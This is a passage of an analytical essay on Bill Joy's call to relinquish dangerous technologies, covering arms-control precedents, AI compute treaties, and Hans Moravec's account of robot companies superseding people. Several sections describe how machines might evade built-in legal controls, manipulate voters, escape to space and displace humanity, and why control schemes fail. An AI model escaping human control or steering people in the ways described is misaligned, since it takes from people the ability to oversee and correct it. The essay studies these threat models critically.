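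The Soviet Union broke the convention on a huge scale, but that does not show that the relinquishment failed. The United States gave up its weapons, and this did not lead to a Soviet biological attack. Leitenberg found that virtually nothing spread from the Soviet programme to other countries. Guthrie notes that biological weapons have not become widespread in the past half-century, though many people feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. The convention may therefore have left the world with fewer germ weapons.

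Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one violation can do. Soviet bombers could not have carried these weapons to the continental United States. The world could therefore survive this violation, but it might not survive one release of something that copies itself without limit.

The episode now makes whistleblowers look like the most practical part of Joy's plan, since a defecting scientist achieved what diplomats could not. But he came forward 17 years after the signing, and senior scientists had lobbied for the programme. Joy's precedent is also not really an example of what he proposed. The convention bans germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, but its negotiators deliberately left research alone, and biologists began splicing genes within two years of the signing. Countries gave up a use of biology and kept the knowledge, which is much closer to what Joy's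 critics recommended.

### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil agreed that some relinquishment was right and wrote that he and Joy differed only over its "granularity". Kaczynski wanted people to give up all modern technology. Kurzweil understood Joy to want them to give up whole fields, such as nanotechnology, while he himself wanted them to give up particular designs.

He had two main objections to abandoning a field. The first was that nobody could cancel nanotechnology, because it results from a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of engineering, and a great many groups pursue it for different ends. The second was that a broad ban would push the work underground, where terrorists and other reckless people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

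The Soviet programme is an awkward example for the argument that bans drive work underground, because Soviet officials could hide their work behind permitted research only because the ban was narrow. Vaccines and germ weapons need much the same equipment. Under a ban on all biotechnology, a large fermenter would itself be a violation, but under a ban on weapons an inspector would also have to establish what it was for. A narrow ban is easier to accept but harder to check, unless the forbidden design looks different from the permitted ones.

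Secrecy also slows people down. Underground researchers cannot publish, recruit openly or sell what they make. In 1990, after some 18 years of work on genetic engineering, the Soviet Union still had only genetically unmodified strains in its stockpile. Soviet biology was behind the West's to begin with, so secrecy was probably only part of the reason.

### Merkle's broadcast architecture

Kurzweil's chief example of a good narrow ban came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. Its members drafted guidelines for nanotechnology at a workshop in February 1999, a year before Joy's essay appeared. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives the central rule that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment".

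Merkle's broadcast architecture is a way of building a machine that obeys this rule:

1. A bacterium carries the machinery for building a copy of itself and also the complete plans, so it can multiply wherever it finds food.
2. Merkle separates the two. One central computer, preferably large and under direct human control, keeps the plans. The tiny constructors that do the building store none of them.
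3. The computer broadcasts instructions, for example as pulses of pressure, and every constructor carries out each instruction as it arrives.
4. The instructions may tell each constructor to build another constructor, so their number can grow as fast as the operator likes.
5. When the broadcast stops, the building stops. A constructor that escapes has the tools to copy itself but no idea what to do with them.

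Freitas and Merkle point out that part of a living cell already works like this. The nucleus sends chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which build proteins to order. In one experiment, researchers blocked a single kind of message and cut production of its protein by 98 per cent. But each cell carries its own nucleus, which is why Kurzweil thought the architecture impossible in ordinary biology. Other safeguards in the guidelines include making a device depend on an artificial "vitamin" that nature does not supply, or encrypting its plans so that any copying error scrambles them and the device cannot evolve.

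These measures all prevent accidents, but somebody who wants a plague would put the plans on board. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein 2006) conceded that a determined and sophisticated group might manage this, though with considerable difficulty. It also argued that a total ban which was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. That is a fair point against Joy, but a voluntary guideline has the same gap, and probably a wider one. Against people who ignore them, the guidelines offer monitoring and perhaps an artificial immune system, which is the shield Joy feared.

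Joy and the institute were closer than their public dispute implied. In May 2000 he joined a discussion of the draft and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The rule has never had a real test, because nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine. One company, Zyvex, endorsed the guidelines in June 2000. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted for a study of safety standards for such machines, but the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

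### Max More's objections

The philosopher Max More argued in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that relinquishment was unworkable and "ethically appalling". The institute was an organisation of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing.

Max More thought relinquishment was unworkable because six billion people would never all agree to forgo technologies that promised cures as well as weapons. States had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. Any relinquishment would therefore be partial, taking power from responsible people and leaving it to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". More welcomed voluntary limits on dangerous designs where safer ones existed, but he expected careless developers to ignore them. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up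 and build the best defences first.

This argument depends on how likely relinquishment is to succeed completely and on whether a partial attempt raises the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 30 per cent if nobody gives up the technology, 5 per cent if everyone does, and 35 per cent if only the responsible do. An attempt at relinquishment then lowers the risk only if its chance of complete success is better than one in six. Max More put that chance at practically zero. But if a partial attempt leaves the risk at 30 per cent, any chance of complete success makes the attempt worthwhile, before counting the benefits lost.

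The American decision to give up biological weapons in 1969 is the closest thing to a test of More's claim, and it counts against him. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme before 1969. American officials had carelessly published technical details of their germ bomblets, and the Soviets apparently copied them. American research had helped to arm the Soviet Union, so racing ahead for defence can make the danger worse. More could reply that the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, while a country that gave up superintelligence might have nothing comparable. That seems to me his best answer, and the biological case cannot show whether it is right.

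More's moral objection was that delay kills people. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time, and thought that anyone who held back a cure shared the blame. About 60 million people die each year, out of some eight billion alive. If relinquishment delayed a cure for every cause of death by ten years, 600 million more people would die, or 7.5 per cent of the living. Even on that assumption, which is generous to More's argument, relinquishment would save lives if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points, without counting future generations. Joy's estimates of the risk are high enough to allow a cut of that size, but More did not believe relinquishment would reduce the risk at all.

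More added that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it did improve the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and progress above "mere survival". People may take that risk with their own lives, but More's choice would also risk the lives of everybody who disagreed. His third objection was that relinquishment would bring authoritarian control and still fail, but he left the argument for another article. Joy's own list of what inspectors would need to see gives that objection some force.

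### Intelligence has no part to leave out

A fine-grained ban works only if engineers can leave out the dangerous feature. In nanotechnology they could leave out the ability to survive in the wild, since no useful product required it. In a thinking machine, the abilities that would make it dangerous and hard to control are largely the ones that customers pay for, such as planning, persuading and writing software better than any person.

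Developers could agree never to build AI systems that can copy themselves onto other computers. This would reduce the risk of runaway replication that Joy feared, but not the danger from a single, very capable system that never copied itself. Developers could also agree not to build AI that improves itself, but programmers already use AI to write the software for the next AI, and it is hard to say when a useful tool becomes a machine that improves itself.

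Even the broadcast architecture has a rough equivalent in AI. A company that keeps its model on its own servers sends customers answers without the model, and can cut them off. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is like a designer who puts the plans on board every constructor. The comparison breaks down because Merkle's scheme was safe only if the constructors were simple and people controlled the computer that directed them, and with AI, people fear losing control of the central computer itself.

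Regulators can still measure how much computing is used to train a system, which is a crude but usable guide to how capable the system will be.

### Calls to stop, from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped, which would not have surprised More, and Musk announced an AI company of his own that July.

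The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is closer to Joy's position. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Joy set no such conditions for starting again. The statement is short and includes no method of checking compliance. Nobody can tell in advance whether a system would fall under the prohibition, because developers do not know exactly what a system will be able to do until they have trained it.

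The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, proposed a draft treaty under which states would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed for a year would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations (16 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷). The largest unmonitored group would therefore need about two years to reach the training limit. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the limit.

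This helps solve Joy's verification problem, because training the largest AI models takes large facilities and rare materials, which he expected the dangerous technologies not to need. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier. A hundred thousand H100s with their cooling draw around 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and are hard to hide. Jacobstein pointed out in 2006 that nuclear controls had partly worked because the raw materials were scarce, whereas nanotechnology could use carbon. In this respect AI is, for now, more like nuclear weapons than nanotechnology.

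The problem returns as training takes less computing. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as three electric cars charging at home and would fit in a basement. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. A finished model also needs far fewer chips to run than to train, and anyone who steals the file can copy it.

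The drafters therefore also wanted to restrict some research into better training methods. This restriction resembles Joy's idea of limiting the pursuit of knowledge, and the kind of clause that negotiators struck from the biological convention. Inspectors can count chips but would struggle to find a researcher with a better algorithm. A treaty also has to deal with countries that refuse to join, and de Garis expected disagreement over building such machines to end in war.

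Governments have asked for less. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Geneva talks suggest this deadline is optimistic. Their working group began under a 2022 mandate, must report to a conference in 2027 and decides by consensus. In August the United States was still questioning the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

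A week after Guterres, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind one principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree in 2027 on a "Manchester Compact". According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These measures would regulate AI, but companies would go on building it.

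Burnham's principle may require more than the compact does. Britain's own AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government that took literally the principle that humans must always stay in control would have to forbid the next generation of systems until somebody could show that humans would control them.

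## Succession: how machines would come to replace people

Moravec did not think any government could hold back the next generation of machines for long. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, he told Charles Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and that most of humanity would starve if technology went into reverse. His reason, given in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot*, was that every step towards intelligent robots profits whoever takes it, so somebody will take it unless there is a cataclysm.

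His prediction runs as follows. The first three steps are claims about engineering and the last three are claims about economics.

1. Human culture already passes on information outside the genes, and machines will become able to carry it on without people.
2. Robots will improve in stages until, around 2040, they do every job better than any person.
3. Makers can choose what a robot is motivated to do, so they can build robot companies that obey the law willingly.
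4. In a free market, robot companies would outbid people for materials, energy and space.
5. Taxes on those companies, paid out as pensions, can prevent this for as long as people control the law.
6. Some machines will eventually escape the law, and they will outgrow the ones that remain under it.

### The genetic takeover

Moravec took the phrase "genetic takeover" from Graham Cairns-Smith, a Glasgow chemist who proposed that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals. Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of writings about the theory, explains how this might have worked. A clay crystal can grow, break and grow again, and the pieces may inherit its pattern of flaws. Organic molecules would have stuck to the clay and at first helped it grow. Once they could copy themselves without it, the clay would have dropped out.

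In 1987 Moravec gave a talk at the first conference on artificial life called "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway", and *Mind Children* opens with the same idea. Our distant ancestors passed on almost everything through their genes. People also pass on a fast-growing store of knowledge, kept in their heads, in libraries and in computers, which still depends on people to maintain it. Moravec wrote that our DNA "will find itself out of a job" once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, because the store of knowledge will then no longer need people.

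The clay theory has found little support. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry objected that nobody had convincingly demonstrated heredity in clay. The physicist Paul Davies also found very little evidence for the theory, but thought the principle of a takeover sound. Moravec's argument doesn't need the clay theory, since it depends on whether machines can do without people and not on what happened four billion years ago. But without the theory he loses his one example of a carrier of heredity that vanished completely. Most biologists think that RNA carried the genes before DNA did, and RNA still functions in every living cell, so a takeover can leave the older carrier in use.

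### Four generations of robots

In 1993 Moravec expected robots to pass through four generations of about ten years each.

| Dates | Instructions a second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1 billion | reptile | moves around ordinary buildings and handles ordinary objects |
| 2010–2020 | 30 billion | mammal | learns from its own successes and failures |
| 2020–2030 | 1 trillion | primate | simulates the world and practises in the simulation |
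| 2030–2040 | 3 trillion | human | reasons about what it simulates |

The last speed is probably a mistake, because it is less than a third of what Moravec thought a brain needed. Moravec (1994) raised it to 30 trillion in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*.

His example was a robot working in a kitchen that is too cramped for one step of its task. A first-generation robot fails, and its owner has to rearrange the kitchen or find different software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and then finds a way round the problem. A third-generation robot rehearses the job many times in simulation and probably gets it right the first time. A fourth-generation robot can also work out things nobody mentioned. Told that the water is running in the bathtub, it foresees the overflow and goes to turn off the tap. Each time, supercomputers at the factory do the learning for one generation, and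 ten years later the robots carry enough computing power to do it themselves.

Companies would automate from the bottom up, starting with the assembly line, then bookkeeping, product design, planning and finally management. Moravec told Platt that by around 2040 there would be no job that people could do better than machines.

James Case, a mathematician who reviewed *Robot* for an applied mathematics newsletter, doubted that robots would replace workers in the order Moravec expected. According to Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, Moravec pictured the workforce as a triangle with low-paid jobs at the base, where robots would enter and push people upward until they were forced out at the top. Case argued that automation was then removing jobs in the middle, such as those of skilled production workers and middle managers. The remaining jobs were either too complex for a machine or too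 badly paid to justify building one. He still expected machines to spread up and down from the middle until they had replaced everyone. Language models have since upset Moravec's order further by taking on programming and mathematics before robots could manage housework. This changes who loses work first, but it does not show that anyone's work is permanently safe.

The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, had a more basic objection to the dates. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he reported asking experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. The question was sensible, because people know their own field best, but the estimate assumed a constant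 rate. Progress sped up, and ten years later AI matches or beats specialists in several of those fields.

Moravec judged the near term less well than the long term. In 1995 he put European unemployment at about 15 per cent and said it would essentially never reverse. The rate in the European Union was nearer 11 per cent, and thirty years later it was about 6. Hanson noted that machines had displaced workers at a modest and fairly steady rate even while computing power grew exponentially, and suggested the reason was that jobs differ enormously in how much computing they need. If Hanson is right, employment figures are a poor guide to how soon machines will be able to do the hardest jobs.

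### How people would be priced out

Joy quoted a passage of *Robot* about a completely free market, in which robot industries would compete vigorously with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". In this account no company is trying to get rid of people, who are priced out as a side effect of competition.

In an example with invented numbers, a woman lives on a fixed pension of $40,000 a year and spends $10,000 of it on land and energy, including what goes into her food. The supply of both is fixed, and robot companies spend a constant share of their output on them, so the price rises in step with output, which doubles every five years.

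| Year | Robot output | Cost of her land and energy | Fixed pension | Pension tied to robot output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 5 | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 10 | 4 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| 15 | 8 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $320,000 |

After ten years the pensioner spends her whole pension on land and energy, and after fifteen it buys only half of what she needs. Robots may be making furniture and films for almost nothing by then, but she still needs food. If her pension is instead a fixed share of robot output, she never falls behind. Her fate depends on the share of output that people receive, which economic growth alone does not determine.

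Robots can build more solar panels, and the larger supply of energy would slow the squeeze, though land is harder to add. Ownership matters more than supply. If the woman owns her plot and the panels on her roof, rising prices make her richer. Hanson expects that after full automation people would live on assets such as shares, patents and property, which should grow about as fast as the economy. He also expects that those without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. He thought such an economy might double every month, in which case the fixed pension in the example above would run out in two months.

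Current economic models mostly support Moravec's view of wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide work into tasks that machines take over in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can get, because there may always be enough work for people. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, and the fixed supply of scarce resources such as land may worsen the fall.

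Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. A person's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, and the share of national income that goes to workers tends towards zero. By Carlsmith's best guess, one H100 chip is fast enough to match a brain, and in 2025 it rented for two or three dollars an hour. If the software existed, human thought would earn roughly that much, and less as chips got cheaper.

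These models describe what happens to wages, and people with low wages would not necessarily starve. People whom the robot economy did not need could still grow food and cut hair for one another, as they do now, but only on land that the robot companies had not bought. Whether they starved would therefore depend on ownership and law.

When the magazine *Salon* asked him about Moravec in 2000, Joy similarly replied that people had designed the economic system and could choose a social safety net, whatever anyone's idea of profit or destiny. The pseudonymous T0Morrow quoted the remark in a mailing-list post, *Bill Joy interviewed in Salon* (2000), and thought Joy misunderstood spontaneous order. Moravec was closer to Joy than either the post or Joy's essay would suggest. His free-market account described what would happen if nobody intervened, and he wanted governments to intervene heavily.

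### The marsupials of South America

Moravec supported his argument about the squeeze with an episode from prehistory. He wrote that ten million years ago sea separated North and South America, and South America was full of marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. After the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems came down from the north and wiped out almost all the southern marsupials in "only a few thousand years". He argued that superior robots would affect people in the same way.

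Little of this is accurate. South America's large plant-eaters were mostly not marsupials. They belonged to native groups such as the notoungulates and astrapotheres, and *Metabolic skinflint or spendthrift*, a 2025 study of ground sloths, notes that two families of native plant-eaters, the toxodontids and macraucheniids, lasted until the late Pleistocene. By then the land bridge was more than two million years old. Marsupials also survive in South America, which still has about a hundred species of opossum.

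The animals that best fit Moravec's story are the sparassodonts, relatives of the marsupials that were the continent's top mammalian predators. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, used fossils to estimate how fast sparassodont species appeared and died out. Extinctions began to outnumber new species about 17 million years ago, some 14 million years before the land bridge, and the group died out about three million years ago. Tarquini and colleagues found that the decline was correlated with the variety of prey, the climate and the rise of the Andes, but not with the number of rival predators. They warned against assuming competition without testing for it.

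In *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American sabre-tooth*, Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024) compared the climates in which fossils of *Thylacosmilus*, a sabre-toothed sparassodont of about 120 kilograms, and *Smilodon*, the sabre-toothed cat from the north, are found. They concluded that the two had probably never met, although they seem the most obvious pair of rivals. The study had only 12 *Thylacosmilus* records for the main period it compared, so a few new finds could change this conclusion.

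Northern mammals did come out ahead in the exchange. Juan Carrillo and colleagues analysed about 20,000 fossil records to find out why, he told Azar (2020) in *QnAs with Juan Carrillo*. Native South American mammals had suffered heavy extinctions before the main exchange, which left fewer of them to go north. A cooler and drier climate, new diseases, or better predators among the first arrivals may have caused the extinctions. Carrillo called the claim that southern mammals were less competitive oversimplified, and wrote in *The puzzling history of South American mammals* that the cause of the extinctions remains "an exciting and open question". Competition may have played some part, but Moravec's figure of a few thousand years is at least hundreds of times too short.

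His general rule, that species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors, is also nearly empty if "superior" just means "surviving". He mentioned a better example in the same passage, what humans have done to countless other species. People who cleared forests for farmland usually had nothing against the animals there, but they wanted the land and the animals had no way to buy it.

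### Pensions from birth

Moravec saw that an automated economy might first run out of customers. Service workers live on the spending of farm and factory workers. When robots replace those workers, that spending disappears, because robots don't buy services. In what he called the ridiculous extreme, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could afford.

Shareholders would still have money, since owners collect dividends whether or not they work. Moravec compared this to feudalism, with robots as the serfs, and thought the majority would vote it down. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, head of the automation division at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec himself preferred to use Social Security, the American state pension. Taxes on robot companies would subsidise the fund, and the government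 would gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that despite his "free-market reflexes" he thought redistribution was the only answer.

Moravec expected that only people would vote. He saw no precedent or motive for giving robots that right, and called the vote "one of the very few advantages humans retain". He thought voters' main job in this century would be to protect their pensions.

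He offered Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as working models, where oil and foreign workers play the part of the robots and most citizens seem content. Citizens there do live well on wealth they do not produce, as he argued, but in none of the three can they vote the government out, and the pension survives because rulers choose to pay it. This makes the three countries awkward models for his scheme, which depends on the vote.

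Another weakness of taxes is that heavy ones would drive robot companies away. Moravec treated this as a virtue, because it would teach a region "modesty of expectation". But robot companies need no trained workers and can move almost anywhere, and he expected poorer countries to attract them with lower taxes. Suppose that in the example above this competition halves the tax rate every ten years. The pension tied to robot output still grows, but the cost of land and energy grows faster, and after twenty years both are $160,000. From then on, her pension no longer covers the cost. Moravec told Blair that the scheme would need "a little bit of human collusion" and international rules.

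### Law inside the machines

Moravec wanted to build obedience into the robot companies so that they would pay the tax. He imagined that each company would have powerful modules for planning and much simpler ones that score possible outcomes as good or bad. Legislators would put the law into the scoring modules, perhaps all of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust rules and weights to settle conflicts between them. A company built this way would not want to cheat, but it might still find "creative interpretations" of the law, so he allowed for a period of tuning.

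He added further protections in case the tuning failed. "Police" clauses would require law-abiding companies to act together against an outlaw, by refusing to deal with it or by force. Antitrust clauses would require any company that grew too large to split into competitors, so that none could overpower the rest. Other clauses would limit what companies could sell to people who wanted to do harm.

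The police clauses conflict with the antitrust clauses, because they require companies to combine whenever they identify an outlaw, and antitrust rules exist to stop companies from combining. The companies themselves would have to judge who the outlaw was, and their judgments would be too fast and complex for any human court to follow. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. "Everything will depend on the way in which we create it." He thought that writing these laws would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

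The engineering premise is that makers can settle a machine's motives in advance. *Robot* describes every nuance of those motives as a design choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), who helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a year later, objected in a mailing-list exchange headed *Re: FAQ Additions* that goals "could and would come into existence on their own". His objection leads into the goal-misspecification argument.

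Another difficulty in Moravec's account is that robot companies could influence the voters who set their taxes. He wrote that the companies would compete for customers by building ever more accurate models of human psychology, then steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He described this as companies doing their job. But a company that can steer what a person buys can probably also steer how that person votes, and the built-in law would have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation in every advertisement.

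### How the arrangement breaks down

Moravec expected the replacement of people to begin in space. High taxes on large and dangerous plants would push robot companies off the Earth, while competition for customers would force them to do research on an ever larger scale. A small "seed colony" sent to an asteroid could build whatever it needed from local material and sunlight, and report its results to the parent company. This would be safe while the parent existed, but a company that failed might leave behind a research division with no owner, no customers and no taxes to pay, which Moravec called "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

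The orphaned division would keep its built-in laws but would seldom meet a situation they covered, and it would go on redesigning itself without human voters to approve the changes.

People would leave Earth too. Moravec thought that a person who became an extensible robot would be dangerous, since no corporate law would bind such a mind. He proposed to let people on Earth improve their biology within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal human status, along with the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money for a homestead in space. Voters might let an emigrant leave behind a copy adjusted to prefer staying. Moravec called both the former humans and the former companies Exes, and he expected that after they had traded enough designs, nobody could tell which had been which.

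Selection would then shape the Exes' character. Each Ex would have a detailed design that it often changed and a "constitution" of basic principles that it rarely changed. Exes with effective constitutions would spread and others would die out, so the constitutions would evolve much as genes do. Moravec hoped that decency would be one of the principles that survived. A human being can keep up relationships with about two hundred people, but an Ex could remember billions, so a cheat would soon run out of partners. This argument is reasonable for Exes that trade with one another, but it doesn't apply to anyone with nothing to trade. Moravec also wrote that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and he expected this to be routine for humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth" before leaving.

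Moravec expected the Exes to convert all the matter they could reach into computing machinery, and to shrink it to get more thought from each gram. He told Platt that war would be rare, because fighting wastes energy and a third party can take what is left. The converted region would expand until it reached the Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said, and he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He did not count this as a loss, partly because he thought the machines would probably reconstruct humanity in simulation out of interest in their own past.

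A lawmaker could close the gap that Moravec described, for instance by requiring every space division to shut down when its parent company fails. Moravec also suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence. But a single escape would be enough to defeat these measures, because in his account the untaxed economy grows faster than the taxed one. If Earth's robot economy doubled every ten years and the one in space doubled every five, a space economy that started at a thousandth of Earth's size would catch up in about a hundred years. After that, Earth would be the weaker side and would have to maintain its defence indefinitely.

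### Gradual disempowerment

In Moravec's account, robot companies on Earth stay loyal and the threat comes from beyond it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control on Earth even if no machine escaped and no AI sought power. They wrote that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well, partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to treat people well.

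Kulveit and colleagues expect formal controls such as the vote, which Moravec would have pointed to, to weaken as well, because the systems affect one another. Companies that earn their money without human workers can spend it on lobbying, and on media that change what voters want. A government that gets its revenue from those companies has more reason to listen to them and less to listen to citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their 2025 essays *The Intelligence Curse*, compared this to countries that live on oil, whose rulers can often neglect their people. The Gulf states that reassured Moravec belong to this group, though they have been unusually generous with the money. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if they are already strong, but its government still needs Norwegians to work.

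The main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that AI could help people defend their position. If everyone had an assistant that reliably served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing influence and advise them what to do. People in Moravec's scenario have no such assistants, because the robot companies have the machines and people receive pensions. Even with such assistants, competition may discourage people from acting on the warnings. A firm that keeps people in charge for people's benefit may lose business to one that does not, and a country that taxes AI heavily may lose the industry to its neighbour. Moravec had already identified that pressure in 1993, and his only answer was international rules on taxing the robot companies.

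## Whether being replaced by machines would be a loss

Moravec expected machines to take over and did not mind. When Platt spoke of humanity's demise, Moravec answered that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and that people would no more go extinct than parents do when their children grow up. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, borrowed Moravec's phrase "mind-children" in his *Scientific American* essay *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), and answered the title question with "Yes, but they will be our children."

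The comparison is comforting because several things are usually true of human children at once. Their parents made and taught them, they grow up caring about much the same things as their parents, and their lives matter for their own sake. They also don't push their parents out, since most parents chose to have children and die of other causes. Machines could meet some of these conditions and fail others, as three imagined cases show.

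| Heirs | Made and taught by people | Share human values | Lives matter in themselves | The replaced agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human children | yes | largely | yes | largely |
| Machines that remember people but feel nothing | yes | only in behaviour | no | yes |
| Machines that flourish but share no human values | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Machines with human values that displace unwilling people | yes | yes | yes | no |

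Every row has a "yes" under descent, so descent cannot be what separates a good outcome from a bad one.

### Descent

Moravec counted machines as family because people pass on culture as well as genes. Adoptive parents would agree that a child can be theirs without sharing their DNA, so being made of metal does not rule a machine out. But almost anything people make descends from them in this sense. The replicators that might turn the biosphere to dust would also be products of human minds, yet nobody would call them heirs. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast interviewer, similarly said that the Nazis were human, but that people who knew the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing them power.

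Joy wrote that robots "would in no sense be our children", even if people downloaded their own minds into them, because a robot's existence would probably not resemble a human one. "In no sense" is too strong, since people would have brought the robots into existence. Joy's better objection was that his grandmother, a nurse who distrusted the overuse of antibiotics, would have thought it arrogant to design a "replacement species" while people have such trouble making simple things work. His own career had taught him that engineers overestimate their ability to design things, which is a reason to doubt that the machines would turn out as their makers hoped.

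### Values that drift

Moravec thought robots would begin with human values because they would learn everything they knew from people. He hoped those values would last because Exes would benefit from treating one another decently, and he asked why anyone would choose to become a psychopath.

But in Moravec's account even an Ex's constitution evolves. If each revision keeps 99 per cent of the original principles that remain, about 37 per cent are left after 100 revisions and less than one per cent after 500. The revisions might also come quickly. Minsky imagined mind-children that think a million times faster than people, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year. They would live through a thousand years of experience in under nine hours. Parents have decades to get used to their children's opinions, but these mind-children could become strangers to us within a day.

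The mathematician Roger Penrose, who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books in 1990, was alarmed by Moravec's calm about a future of evolving programs outside human control. Penrose pointed out that natural selection had been operating for thousands of millions of years, and found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust a new version of it inside computers. Biological evolution is not very reassuring either, since it produced parasites such as tapeworms. Moravec himself expected parasites to evolve among the Exes, which suggests that decency would not be the only trait to help them survive.

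A defender of succession can reply that human values drift too. A villager from the year 1000 would be appalled by much of modern life, but few people today think the change was a disaster. Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who now argues for succession, told Patel that children will always develop values their parents find strange. This is a good reply to anyone who wants the future to keep today's values exactly. But human values have drifted only within limits, because every generation has had much the same body, feared pain and mostly loved its children. People also gave up some old values, such as the acceptance of slavery, for reasons they could have explained to their ancestors. Selection among Exes would favour whatever values spread, whether or not anyone could justify them to us.

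Machines might still flourish without sharing any of our values. They might be contented beings with no friendship, music or humour, absorbed in pursuits that would bore any human. Their lives would be good for them. Most people would be pleased to hear of such a civilisation around another star, but much less pleased to give it the Earth. Moravec has to defend handing over the Earth, and he did so partly by playing down what people would lose. He asked Platt whether we really want "more millennia of the same old human soap opera" and promised far more interesting stories, which would be an improvement only if there were somebody to find them interesting.

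### Heirs that feel nothing

Penrose also objected that Moravec had taken for granted that a machine which thinks like a person is conscious like one. He set out three positions:

1. Consciousness arises from any sufficiently elaborate computation, whether a brain or a set of cogs and wheels carries it out. Moravec assumed this.
2. A computer could imitate everything a brain does without being conscious. Searle held this view.
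3. The brain does something that no computation can imitate, so computers will never match human understanding. Penrose argued for this himself.

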